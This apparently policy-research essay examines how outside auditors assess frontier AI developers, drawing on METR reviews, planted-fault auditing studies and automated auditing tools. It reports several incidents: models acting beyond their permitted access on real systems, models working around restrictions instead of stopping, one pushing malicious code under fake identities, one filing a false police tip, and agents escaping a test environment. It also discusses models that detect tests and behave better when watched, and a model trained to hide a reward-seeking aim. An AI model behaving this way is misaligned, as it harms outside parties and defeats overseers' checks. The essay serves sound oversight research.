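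An auditor may examine a company's best-known model and overlook a riskier one. Developers keep many versions at once, including research models, previews for business partners, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. For example, an auditor might correctly find that a public chatbot refuses every request to write malicious code, while the developer's engineers use an unfiltered version that can edit the company's own software. That version may be more dangerous, and the auditor may not have been told about it.

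An inspector may test the right model in the wrong configuration. A system's behavior depends on its standing instructions, filters, memory and tools, and the developer can change any of these after the test without altering the model. The FAA had a similar problem with the redesign of MCAS.

Combining safe parts can produce an unsafe system. A model that is harmless in a single chat may do damage when a program links many of its actions together over several days. A developer may also protect its public service well but its stored model weights badly, and an evaluator who knows only the public service cannot detect that weakness. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen AI research from at least two frontier companies.

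Know-how is even harder to obtain from outside. A developer's staff may know which internal test gives unreliable results, or which team tends to ignore warnings near a release date. An evaluator who can only query the model cannot learn this, and interviews help only if she asks the right people.

A general assurance firm may lack both field and system knowledge. Its auditors can confirm that the developer ran a safety test, that the right manager approved the result and that staff followed up on the problems it revealed, but they may not be able to tell whether the test measured anything useful. Their skill in tracing records still matters, as the missing bolts on the Alaska Airlines aircraft showed. They might notice that a developer often releases updates without the review its policy requires, which a specialist in model behaviour might never check. Desai argues that an audit needs both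 kinds of expertise and that neither qualifies someone to assess everything.

Government institutes can know more than the developer about a particular danger. A security agency may have classified knowledge of weapons or of how hostile states break into computer systems, which a developer's staff would lack. The agency might recognise that an apparently harmless answer from the model was the missing step in an attack. This knowledge doesn't help it find out how the developer trained the model or which versions exist.

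### Four levels of reliance on the company's word

An auditor who knows little about a system has to take more of the company's claims on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much trust an audit involved. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's account. At AAL-4, she would expect to catch a company that was trying to deceive her.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What she takes on trust |
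|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Answers from several versions of a model, and a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells her |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some internal workings, safety documents, samples of logs, and staff | That her samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving her |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data, relevant staff and decisions | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
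| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Very little |

An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. She could find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests and obvious conflicts between a company's policy and its documents, but she could not find abilities that take special skill to bring out or discover that staff ignore the policy in practice.

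At AAL-2, the auditor bases her conclusions mainly on direct evidence. She repeats some of the company's tests to see whether it reported the results fairly, and interviews staff about how they make decisions. She also checks that the model she examined is the one the company released, which would guard against a repeat of the MCAS mistake. She could detect carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not a determined fraud.

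An AAL-3 auditor may examine anything and watches major decisions as the company makes them. AAL-4 uses methods from arms treaty verification, including several independent teams and physical checks on the company's computer chips. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only AAL-1 achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be possible by the middle of the year, and the two higher levels in 2027 at the earliest, if companies and others invested heavily. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as an early goal for the leading developers. They consider METR's review of an Anthropic risk report one of the first AAL-1 audits.

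The levels are useful because two reports that both find no serious problems may rest on very different evidence. But the levels mainly measure how much the auditor relies on the company's honesty, and an honest company may be unaware of the same problems as the auditor. At AAL-3, auditors can still miss faults that the whole industry overlooks, such as unknown weaknesses in the best alignment methods. AAL-4 gives auditors better protection against deception but doesn't improve their understanding of alignment.

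The detection model shows how much this could matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AAL-4 auditor has complete access, examines the right place 90% of the time, and works for an organisation that acts on 90% of the faults she recognises. If even the best experts would recognise only 20% of serious faults, her audit would detect about 16% of them (1 × 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.9).

### Private or public auditors

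Brundage and colleagues want private organisations to do most of the auditing, while governments set minimum standards, accredit the auditors and penalise negligence, much as they do in financial auditing. The main reason is that most governments find it hard to hire and keep enough specialists, and are slow to adjust when the technology changes. A largely private system would also stop any single institution from having too much power over AI. Several co-authors work for organisations that carry out or certify assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, so they know the work well, and their employers could benefit from more of it.

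CAISI's troubles support the doubts about government inspectors. It has lost senior staff, and its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A public inspector doesn't depend on the developer for income, but politicians may want a popular company to pass or an unpopular one to fail.

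The shortage of specialists affects private auditors too, since they recruit from the same small pool as governments and developers. A developer that can outbid a government for staff can probably outbid a non-profit. Public inspectors can also become very capable when they have enough time and authority, as the European Central Bank's review of banks' models showed.

Private auditors also depend more on the companies they inspect. An auditor whose contract limits her access cannot compel a developer to show her more, whereas the EU's AI Office can. She may also lose a client if she reports bad news. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this danger and cite Enron and Wirecard, two companies whose financial auditors failed to expose major frauds. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) raises the concern that careless auditors could undercut careful ones. Its writer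 sells audits and so has an interest in keeping out cheap rivals, but notified bodies faced the same pressure.

The Federation of American Scientists suggests a compromise for the federal cyber benchmark, in which research centres that the government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would check the standards and agencies would keep the final decision. The centres have technical staff and secure buildings, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not rely on developers for money. But they would depend on the government whose standards they were checking.

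Expertise is a good reason to let people outside government carry out audits, but not to let developers choose and pay them. A public body could appoint private auditors and charge developers a fee, which would keep most of the benefit of private expertise and remove much of the pressure on auditors to please developers.

### Five differences from the older industries

Aviation, banking and medical devices offer many possible remedies for weak inspection. Frontier AI differs from these fields in five ways, and each difference could stop a remedy taken from them from working.

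Frontier AI changes much faster than aircraft or medical devices, which can take more than a year to certify. If a developer makes one important change to its system a month, an auditor who takes three months will report on a system that has already changed about three times. A remedy for the expertise gap in AI has to produce results within weeks, or help the auditor notice when a change has made her findings obsolete.

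Frontier AI audits also have no settled pass mark for the chance that a model helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control. Aircraft engineers, by contrast, have numerical limits for hazardous failures, and bank examiners have published thresholds for exceptions. Developers know best which limits their own models would pass, so they have an advantage in any negotiation over where to set the pass mark.

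Data on serious AI failures are scarce, whereas banks can backtest their trading models every year and aviation investigators have decades of accidents to study. Brundage and colleagues reviewed the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, but a list of incidents can't show how often systems fail, because nobody counts the occasions when nothing went wrong. Some insurers refuse to cover AI-related harm partly because they can't estimate the risk. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed incidents. Such near-misses may help inspectors estimate how often models exceed their limits, but they reveal much less about how often that would lead to catastrophe.

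Inspectors also have few firms to compare. Economists needed data from many banks to detect bias in the banks' risk estimates, but only six companies signed the Accord. Suppose an auditor suspects that the three under most commercial pressure understate their risks. Even if those three reported the three lowest figures, that pattern would occur by chance one time in 20. A private auditor with so few possible clients may also hesitate to offend any of them.

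Finally, the system may behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly during emissions tests because engineers had programmed them to detect the tests. A frontier model may detect a test without anyone having intended it, and behave better than in ordinary use. The developer's own results would then be misleading too, and an auditor who repeated the developer's tests perfectly would reach the same wrong conclusion.

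## What outside assessments of frontier AI have found and missed

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are among the most complete public records of outsiders assessing a frontier developer. In each, METR explains what the company gave it and how far it accepts the company's conclusions.

### The misalignment review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the models the company had by mid-July. One long section deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

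Anthropic reached that rating by combining several claims. It argued that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities" and that severe misalignment across most situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It also argued that if a model did misbehave, monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They called their review "relatively lightweight" and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so every test result and description of the monitoring came from Anthropic. They did not query the models, though even an audit at the lowest AI Assurance Level would normally include some queries. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but it redacted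 nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after hearing from the company but kept all their conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

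Anthropic and its reviewers thus agreed on the rating but disagreed about much of the case for it. This matters because an argument from limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable. If Anthropic could show that its models had no harmful aims, or that its monitoring would catch them, the case for the rating might still hold for more capable models. Capabilities are also easier for outsiders to check than alignment. They can give a model a task and see whether it succeeds, although it might deliberately do badly. To rule out misalignment, they have to search for a fault that may appear only in situations nobody has tried.

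The doubt about methods limits how reassuring the rating is. If the methods would usually rate a high-risk model "low" as well, a "low" rating is weak evidence that the risk is low, just as a clean audit is weak evidence when the auditors would miss most problems.

The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. These led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without that information, an equally expert reader of the public version would probably have rated the monitoring too highly. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing a gap in monitoring could help someone exploit it. But the reviewers saw only the examples that Anthropic's staff had found and written up, and could not check whether there were worse ones.

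### What more access changed

METR's other reviews involved different amounts of access. For the first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied internal material, answered questions in writing and let the reviewers interview staff. The reviewers still had to assume that many of the answers were given in good faith.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users' or developer's work. In May, METR (2026) examined the risk of AI automating research and development (R&D). It examined that risk again in November, with much more access, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

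| Review in 2026 | Non-public material from Anthropic | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| March, sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Five passages missing from the public report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Risk very low but not negligible; some supporting claims weak |
| May, automated R&D | Extra documents, and some material from an earlier review | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
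| October, misalignment | The internal version of the report | Risk probably low; report inadequate for ruling out misalignment |
| November, automated R&D | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Risk low, but the models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold |

In March the reviewers had METR's own measurement of how long a software task Opus 4.6 could complete, and preliminary results from several of its unreleased tests. Their main disagreement was over Anthropic's alignment assessment, which tested how the model tends to behave. They knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. They also wrote that they were more confident the risk was low because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

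Anthropic revised the sabotage report, and METR reviewed both versions. METR recommends reading its review of the original, which contains the objections its reviewers raised before Anthropic made its changes.

In its May *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR used its own research to question survey evidence in Anthropic's report. METR had good reason to be wary of such evidence because its 2025 trial had found that experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster when they had actually taken 19% longer. A reviewer who knew only what Anthropic had submitted could have read the survey correctly and still trusted it too much.

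The November review accompanied a larger study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure what to make of it. More access evidently helped METR disagree more specifically, about the early-warning threshold, but it could not remove this shared uncertainty.

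The public learned much less than METR did. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore have to trust METR's conclusions about this evidence, which METR found hard to interpret.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had warned about this in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). If evaluators publish only an overall judgement, Cotra wrote, outsiders can hardly tell whether they investigated well. The public then has the same difficulty assessing the auditor that the auditor has assessing the developer.

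METR has also relied less on developers' reports in some of its work. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR (2026) had access to internal models at four companies and drew partly on open-ended tasks it designed, including one in which agents tried to hack METR's infrastructure. An evaluator who designs the tests can look for things a company hasn't thought to measure and can compare companies, though this report covered only four.

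### Experiments with planted faults

In a real audit, nobody can count the faults the auditor missed. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault and asking people to find it, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did at Anthropic in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

Developers often train a chat model with a reward model, a second program that imitates human ratings of its answers. Reward models make mistakes, and a chat model can learn to exploit them. The researchers trained a model on documents describing 52 such mistakes, all invented, including a supposed preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of the mistakes, and it began to exploit others that it had only read about. It had acquired a general aim of pleasing reward models, which the researchers also trained it not to admit.

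Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim or how the researchers had trained it. The three teams that could examine its weights and search its training data all found the hidden aim, the fastest in 90 minutes. Their methods included analyzing the model's internal workings, writing prompts designed to make it reveal its aim, and searching the data. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find the aim.

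The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but four teams are too few to show how much. If all four had been equally likely to fail, the one failure would still have fallen on the team with the least access one time in four. That team may also have been less skilled or less lucky. With three successes in four attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19% to 99%.

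To separate the effects of access and expertise, researchers would need to vary them independently. They could give experts and novices the same model, let half of each group see its internals, and repeat this with many teams. If novices who saw the internals did no better than novices who could only query the model, access alone would not be enough to improve their audits.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as secret loyalty to a country. They used an AI agent as the auditor, so they could change its tools while keeping the auditor the same. Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not help the agent find the planted behaviour. Tools for examining a model's internals helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that only queried the model.

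This is fairly direct evidence that an auditor needs skill to benefit from access. It doesn't contradict the earlier exercise, because human experts may make better use of a model's internals than the agent did, and the three successful teams in that exercise also had the training data. It also suggests that a developer could give an auditor full access to its model and barely raise the detection rate.

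However, the detection rate for planted faults is a poor guide to the rate for natural ones. In *AuditBench*, the agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It found the behaviour more easily in models that had learned it from invented documents, like the model in the 2025 exercise, than in models trained on example conversations. Nobody knows which method produces faults more like those that arise by accident in ordinary training.

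Researchers can also plant only faults they can imagine, so these exercises cannot measure how well auditors find kinds of faults nobody has thought of. And participants have good reason to expect a fault, so they will keep looking after a week without results, whereas an auditor of a real model might conclude that there was nothing to find.

### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can make the model look safer than it is. Test scenarios often contain clues, such as an invented company name or an unusually convenient chance to misbehave.

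Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of the situations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. An auditor runs 20 tests. If the model classifies all 20 as real, she is almost certain to see it misbehave at least once. If it has a 90% chance of classifying each one as a test, her chance falls to 46%, and at 99% it falls to 6%.

These figures hold only if the model recognises each test independently of the others. If all 20 tests contain the same clue, the model may recognise all of them or none. With a 90% chance of recognition, the auditor would then have only about a 10% chance of seeing misbehaviour, and running another hundred tests of the same kind would hardly raise it.

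Reading the results more expertly would not help, because they contain no misbehaviour to recognise. But an expert might design more convincing tests or look for signs of test awareness inside the model.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured how well models could tell tests from real conversations. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Those models are now old, and the researchers asked them directly whether they were seeing a test. A model may not consider the question unprompted, or may recognise a test without writing about it.

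The problem has since stopped at least one outside assessor from reaching a conclusion. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), which describes the company's tests of the model, Apollo Research did some preliminary testing before the release. Apollo found no severe misalignment, but the model often mentioned that it might be in a test, so Apollo thought it could learn little without substantial further experiments. Because Apollo understood the problem, it didn't present the result as reassuring, as a less expert auditor might have.

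METR had the same worry about Opus 4.6 in March. Anthropic lists it as a limitation in its August report, conceding that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A model may also behave worse because it thinks a situation isn't real. In the summer of 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave several models a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in total and deliberately left their internet access on. In 10 of the runs, a model took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by an OpenAI model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those 10 runs were among Mythos 5's 43, so one was among the other models' 79.

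In one run, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake identities to get it accepted. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), AISI did not at first know how much the model had believed it was in a fictional test. If it had believed that throughout, the incident would be weaker evidence of how it treats people it knows to be real.

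AISI investigated by replaying the scenario (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). The rate of attacks did not fall when AISI told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that the model thought the target was part of the test, though the model may not have believed AISI.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but their output more often stated that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The two explanations predict similar behaviour in tests but different behaviour outside them. AISI wrote and ran the test itself, without needing to rely on Anthropic's account,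 but could not settle the question from the results.

### Faults that the developer had not noticed

AISI's test found behaviour that neither AISI nor Anthropic had expected. In other cases, a developer had the evidence for months before anyone looked at it.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of its models' actions for cases in which a model might have had internet access. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but the tests were misconfigured.

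The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff noticed them in August while gathering material METR had requested, and found a fourth incident in them, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. METR had not yet examined the transcripts, but its request was useful because it made the staff go through their own records again.

METR had published its review of Opus 4.6 in March, two months after this incident and five months before anyone at Anthropic knew of it. Even if the reviewers had questioned every employee and received honest answers, they wouldn't have heard about it. They were right to suspect undetected misbehaviour, but their confidence was based partly on the lack of major incidents in public use. The January incident doesn't refute their judgement, because it happened in a test, before the model's release and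 without its usual cyber safeguards. However, it shows that a lack of known incidents may only mean that nobody has searched the right records.

This kind of shared ignorance differs from a fault that no one understands, because Anthropic had the transcript. An outsider with access to all its records might have found the incident if she had known which ones to search, so access can help even when the firm has no knowledge to pass on. Anthropic later agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and conversations with employees, who may share confidential information.

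In October, Anthropic reported more unintended actions by Claude on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In most cases, the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

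In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website in July. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

Anthropic's August report covered the models it had in July. If Anthropic had not yet found the false tip when it finished the report, METR's reviewers could not have learned about it even from the internal version. Knowing about the most advanced models might not have helped them either, because an assessor worried about catastrophe has little reason to start with a small model visiting a police website.

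A simpler fault lasted much longer. Anthropic uses filters called classifiers to block requests for help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web, it did not run them on its contractors' roughly 133 million conversations with its models from May 2025 to April 2026. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that the company had not noticed the gap earlier.

Someone could have found this gap without understanding biology or how a classifier works, by listing every route through which people reached the models and checking whether the filters covered each one. METR's reviews in those eleven months dealt with sabotage, so it had no particular reason to make such a list. A general assurance firm might have been more likely to make one.

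### How little is known about detection rates

No public study gives a detection rate for real audits of frontier AI. Calculating one would require knowing how many serious faults existed at the time of the audit, including those nobody has found yet. METR's reviews are also few, and most concern a single developer that chose to invite them.

Anthropic's internal searches for incidents, though not audits, allow a rough estimate of a detection rate. The first search found three of the four incidents of this kind that the company now knows of, so its detection rate was at most 75%, and lower if more incidents remain undiscovered.

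The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. Finding known cases again is a sensible check, but four are too few to make it a strong one. A search that misses three incidents in ten would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴), if its chances of finding each were independent. Anthropic's staff also designed the search after they knew what these four looked like, so it may be worse at finding other kinds of incidents.

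iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that after the incident, AISI also scanned about 40,000 transcripts of its own past tests for similar behaviour it might have missed. Specialist evaluators, like developers, produce far more evidence than their staff can read.

It's hard to say what would count as a missed fault. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and that companies' claims about it are too imprecise to verify or disprove. When an auditor agrees with a developer that a risk is "low", usually neither has said what probability that means.

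## Making the inspector more expert

### Hiring and pay

The UK AI Security Institute could investigate Claude Mythos 5's attack on a real software project because it employs people who can design such tests and question the results. The institute has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, over three times as many as the FAA's Boeing office had in 2021.

British departments must normally fill posts through open competition, which can be too slow for AI researchers, who often expect to start within a week of applying. The Civil Service Commission, which regulates civil service hiring, describes in *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) how it let AISI appoint a few specialists without open competition, provided that the roles fitted agreed limits and candidates passed several interviews. The commission monitored the appointments and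 later raised the number allowed. It also requires the more senior exceptions to be made public, which makes favouritism harder.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays technical staff more than the usual government scale. A 2026 advertisement for its Misuse Red Team, which tries to break developers' safeguards, offers most recruits £65,000 to £145,000. The top figure combines a base salary of £74,605 with a "technical allowance" of £70,395. Leading AI companies can pay several times as much, but AISI also offers early access to models, ample computing power and the chance to publish. It has recruited people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it evidently doesn't need to match their pay.

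Higher pay mainly brings in inspectors who know the field, which helps them design tests and understand the results. AISI's findings suggest that this approach works, although nobody has compared AISI with a similar institute on ordinary government pay. It should suit AI if the specialists keep doing research, as AISI's do. Someone who only reviewed other people's documents would probably fall behind much sooner in AI than in aviation.

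Expertise is of little use to an inspector who cannot examine the model. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to AISI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). AISI has no power to require Anthropic to submit it.

### Moving staff between firms and inspectors

Hiring from developers can also bring in system knowledge and know-how. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. But an inspector who recently worked for a developer may still have friends there, own shares in it or hope to go back.

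Research on this "revolving door" has mixed results. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that lawyers who left the US securities regulator for private law firms had generally pursued their cases more aggressively. A patent applicant gains directly from a lenient examiner, whereas a law firm may want to hire the lawyers who were hardest to beat. An AI evaluator could impress a developer by finding a fault the developer's own staff had missed, or by being easy to work with.

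Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors. During these periods, expertise goes out of date faster in AI than in older fields. If half of what an engineer knows about her former employer's systems went out of date each year, only a quarter would still be useful after a two-year wait. In aviation, where designs stay in use for decades, she would lose far less.

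An inspector could avoid most of this loss by hiring the engineer at once and keeping her off audits of her former employer. She could still teach colleagues how developers train and test models, as long as she didn't reveal trade secrets. But because there are so few developers, that rule might exclude her from a large share of audits.

In a secondment, a developer lends an employee to the inspection body. Secondees bring the most current knowledge but are the least independent, because they will return to the company their findings could damage. Secondment therefore makes more sense for training inspectors than for conducting audits. Inspectors can also learn by working inside the developer while the inspection body continues to pay them, which is close to what resident inspectors do.

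### Inspectors who stay at the firm

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. They walk around the plant, attend meetings and read maintenance records, so they learn things that a visiting inspector might not know to ask about. The NRC limits how long each inspector may stay at one plant so that they don't grow too close to its staff.

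In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a large cavity in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. GAO reported in 2004 that the resident inspectors had known of acid deposits on the lid and of air filters clogged with acid. Being based at the plant gave them broad access, but they lacked the knowledge to realise that these signs could indicate a serious problem, so they did not fully pass the information to NRC colleagues who might have recognised it.

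There is some evidence from banking that inspectors supervise better when they are nearby. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that after a US bank regulator closed local offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail than similar banks. There is also evidence that examiners defer to banks. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and staff told him that examiners were reluctant to challenge banks. JPMorgan's resident examiners likewise accepted the bank's first assurances about the London Whale's trades.

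Outside inspectors' visits to frontier AI developers have been much shorter. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes the only outside investigation, for which three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. The researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report.

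Anthropic has since begun to let evaluators work inside the company. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes evaluators with access comparable to an employee's, who can watch models during training, follow decisions as staff make them and talk to employees. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building this capacity. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive similar access. The stated aim is to close the gap between what evaluators understand and what the company understands.

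Resident inspectors suit AI better than most remedies from older industries. They can learn of a change when the developer makes it, instead of auditing a model that the developer has already replaced. Leicht, who argues for permanent outside staff at AI companies, points out that many serious risks arise from decisions about how to set up training, long before release. An auditor who arrives to test the finished model is too late to question those decisions.

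The independence of these residents is less certain. Anthropic's October announcement calls for evaluators who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture and conceded that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also sells services built around Claude, and Anthropic (2025) announced plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use the model. An evaluator whose employer earns money from Claude has a reason to avoid findings that would put customers off.

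Rotating resident inspectors would help keep them from becoming too familiar with the developer's staff, and less expertise may be lost than at a nuclear plant. A resident's technical knowledge of a model loses much of its value when the developer replaces the model, so a successor has less to catch up on. Her knowledge of the staff lasts longer and is harder to hand over.

### Pooling expertise

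No single inspector is likely to have experts in all of cyberattacks, biology, model internals and company management. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or subcontract the work they cannot do themselves.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review of the 737 MAX shows what inspectors can find when agencies pool their experts. Its 28 members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, and none of the FAA members had worked on certifying the aircraft. They met for four weeks in total and spent two weeks reviewing documents held by Boeing. They found that the FAA had followed its rule for modified aircraft, but that the rule did not adequately address the combined effect of many small changes or their effect on pilots. The FAA's own engineers might have taken that rule for granted. Members also didn't have to agree on recommendations, so a majority could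 not block one made by a lone specialist.

But the team knew from two crashes which system to examine. A pooled audit before an accident would have to search much more widely. Assembling a team also takes time, and the technology may change quickly in the meantime. A standing panel, like those that review some medical devices in the EU, avoids that delay because its members are already appointed.

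Pooling adds less if everyone has the same training. Suppose two teams each have a 30% chance of recognising a fault. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one recognises it is 51% (1 − 0.7²), but if they always miss the same faults, it stays at 30%. An AI audit would therefore gain more from adding a security agency or a factory auditor than a second group of model evaluators. Someone also has to combine the findings, since the FAA's separate groups each knew only part of the truth about MCAS.

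### Accrediting auditors

A government or an insurer may be unable to tell a competent AI auditor from a careless one. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several grades and endorsements for specialties. They also want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit US-listed companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for poor work, and the government would approve its standards.

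Accreditation can keep out plainly unqualified inspectors and may encourage people to enter the field. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) makes the second argument in support of the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill that would have outside experts evaluate developers' safety frameworks. According to the piece, most expertise in frontier AI safety is still inside the companies, but steady demand for verification should draw some of it out.

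But a certificate mostly shows that an auditor knew the field as it was when the exam was written. An auditor who qualified before evaluation awareness became a serious problem might find a model's good behaviour reassuring. Accreditation can also adapt slowly, as it has for EU certifiers that want to cover new types of medical device. If an AI auditing certificate lasted five years, most of the methods it covered could be out of date before it expired.

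Short certificates and practical exams would reduce this danger. An accreditor could give candidates models with planted faults and see how many they find, changing the faults every few months. This would test skill directly, although candidates might learn to find the kinds of fault that examiners tend to plant.

### How automated auditors work

AI can do some of the work that scarce specialists would otherwise do. In Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, an auditor model turns a short instruction, such as to look for flattery, into a test scenario. The auditor writes the user's messages and simulates the files and software that the target model tries to use. A judge model then scores the target's behaviour. In an early test, Anthropic ran Petri on 14 frontier models with 111 instructions and observed deception, attempts to subvert oversight and cooperation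 with misuse.

Other automated auditors, called investigator agents, question the target, form a hypothesis and choose a tool to test it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues let an agent write about 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words) before it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. Another model then checked whether any guess was right. An agent could therefore count as successful with nine wrong guesses, which a real auditor would have to investigate.

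The table also includes results from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). All come from models with planted faults.

| Source | Automated auditor | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | Investigator seeking a hidden aim, working alone | 13% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Many investigators, with their findings combined | 42% |
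| Anthropic, 2025 | Agent holding hundreds of probing conversations | 7 of 10 planted behaviours |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Investigator that could only chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Investigator with the best tool | 58.0% |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | Average across tools on the hardest group of models | 22.2% |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Auditor reading the model's internals, without training data | 12–15%, against under 3% without the new method |

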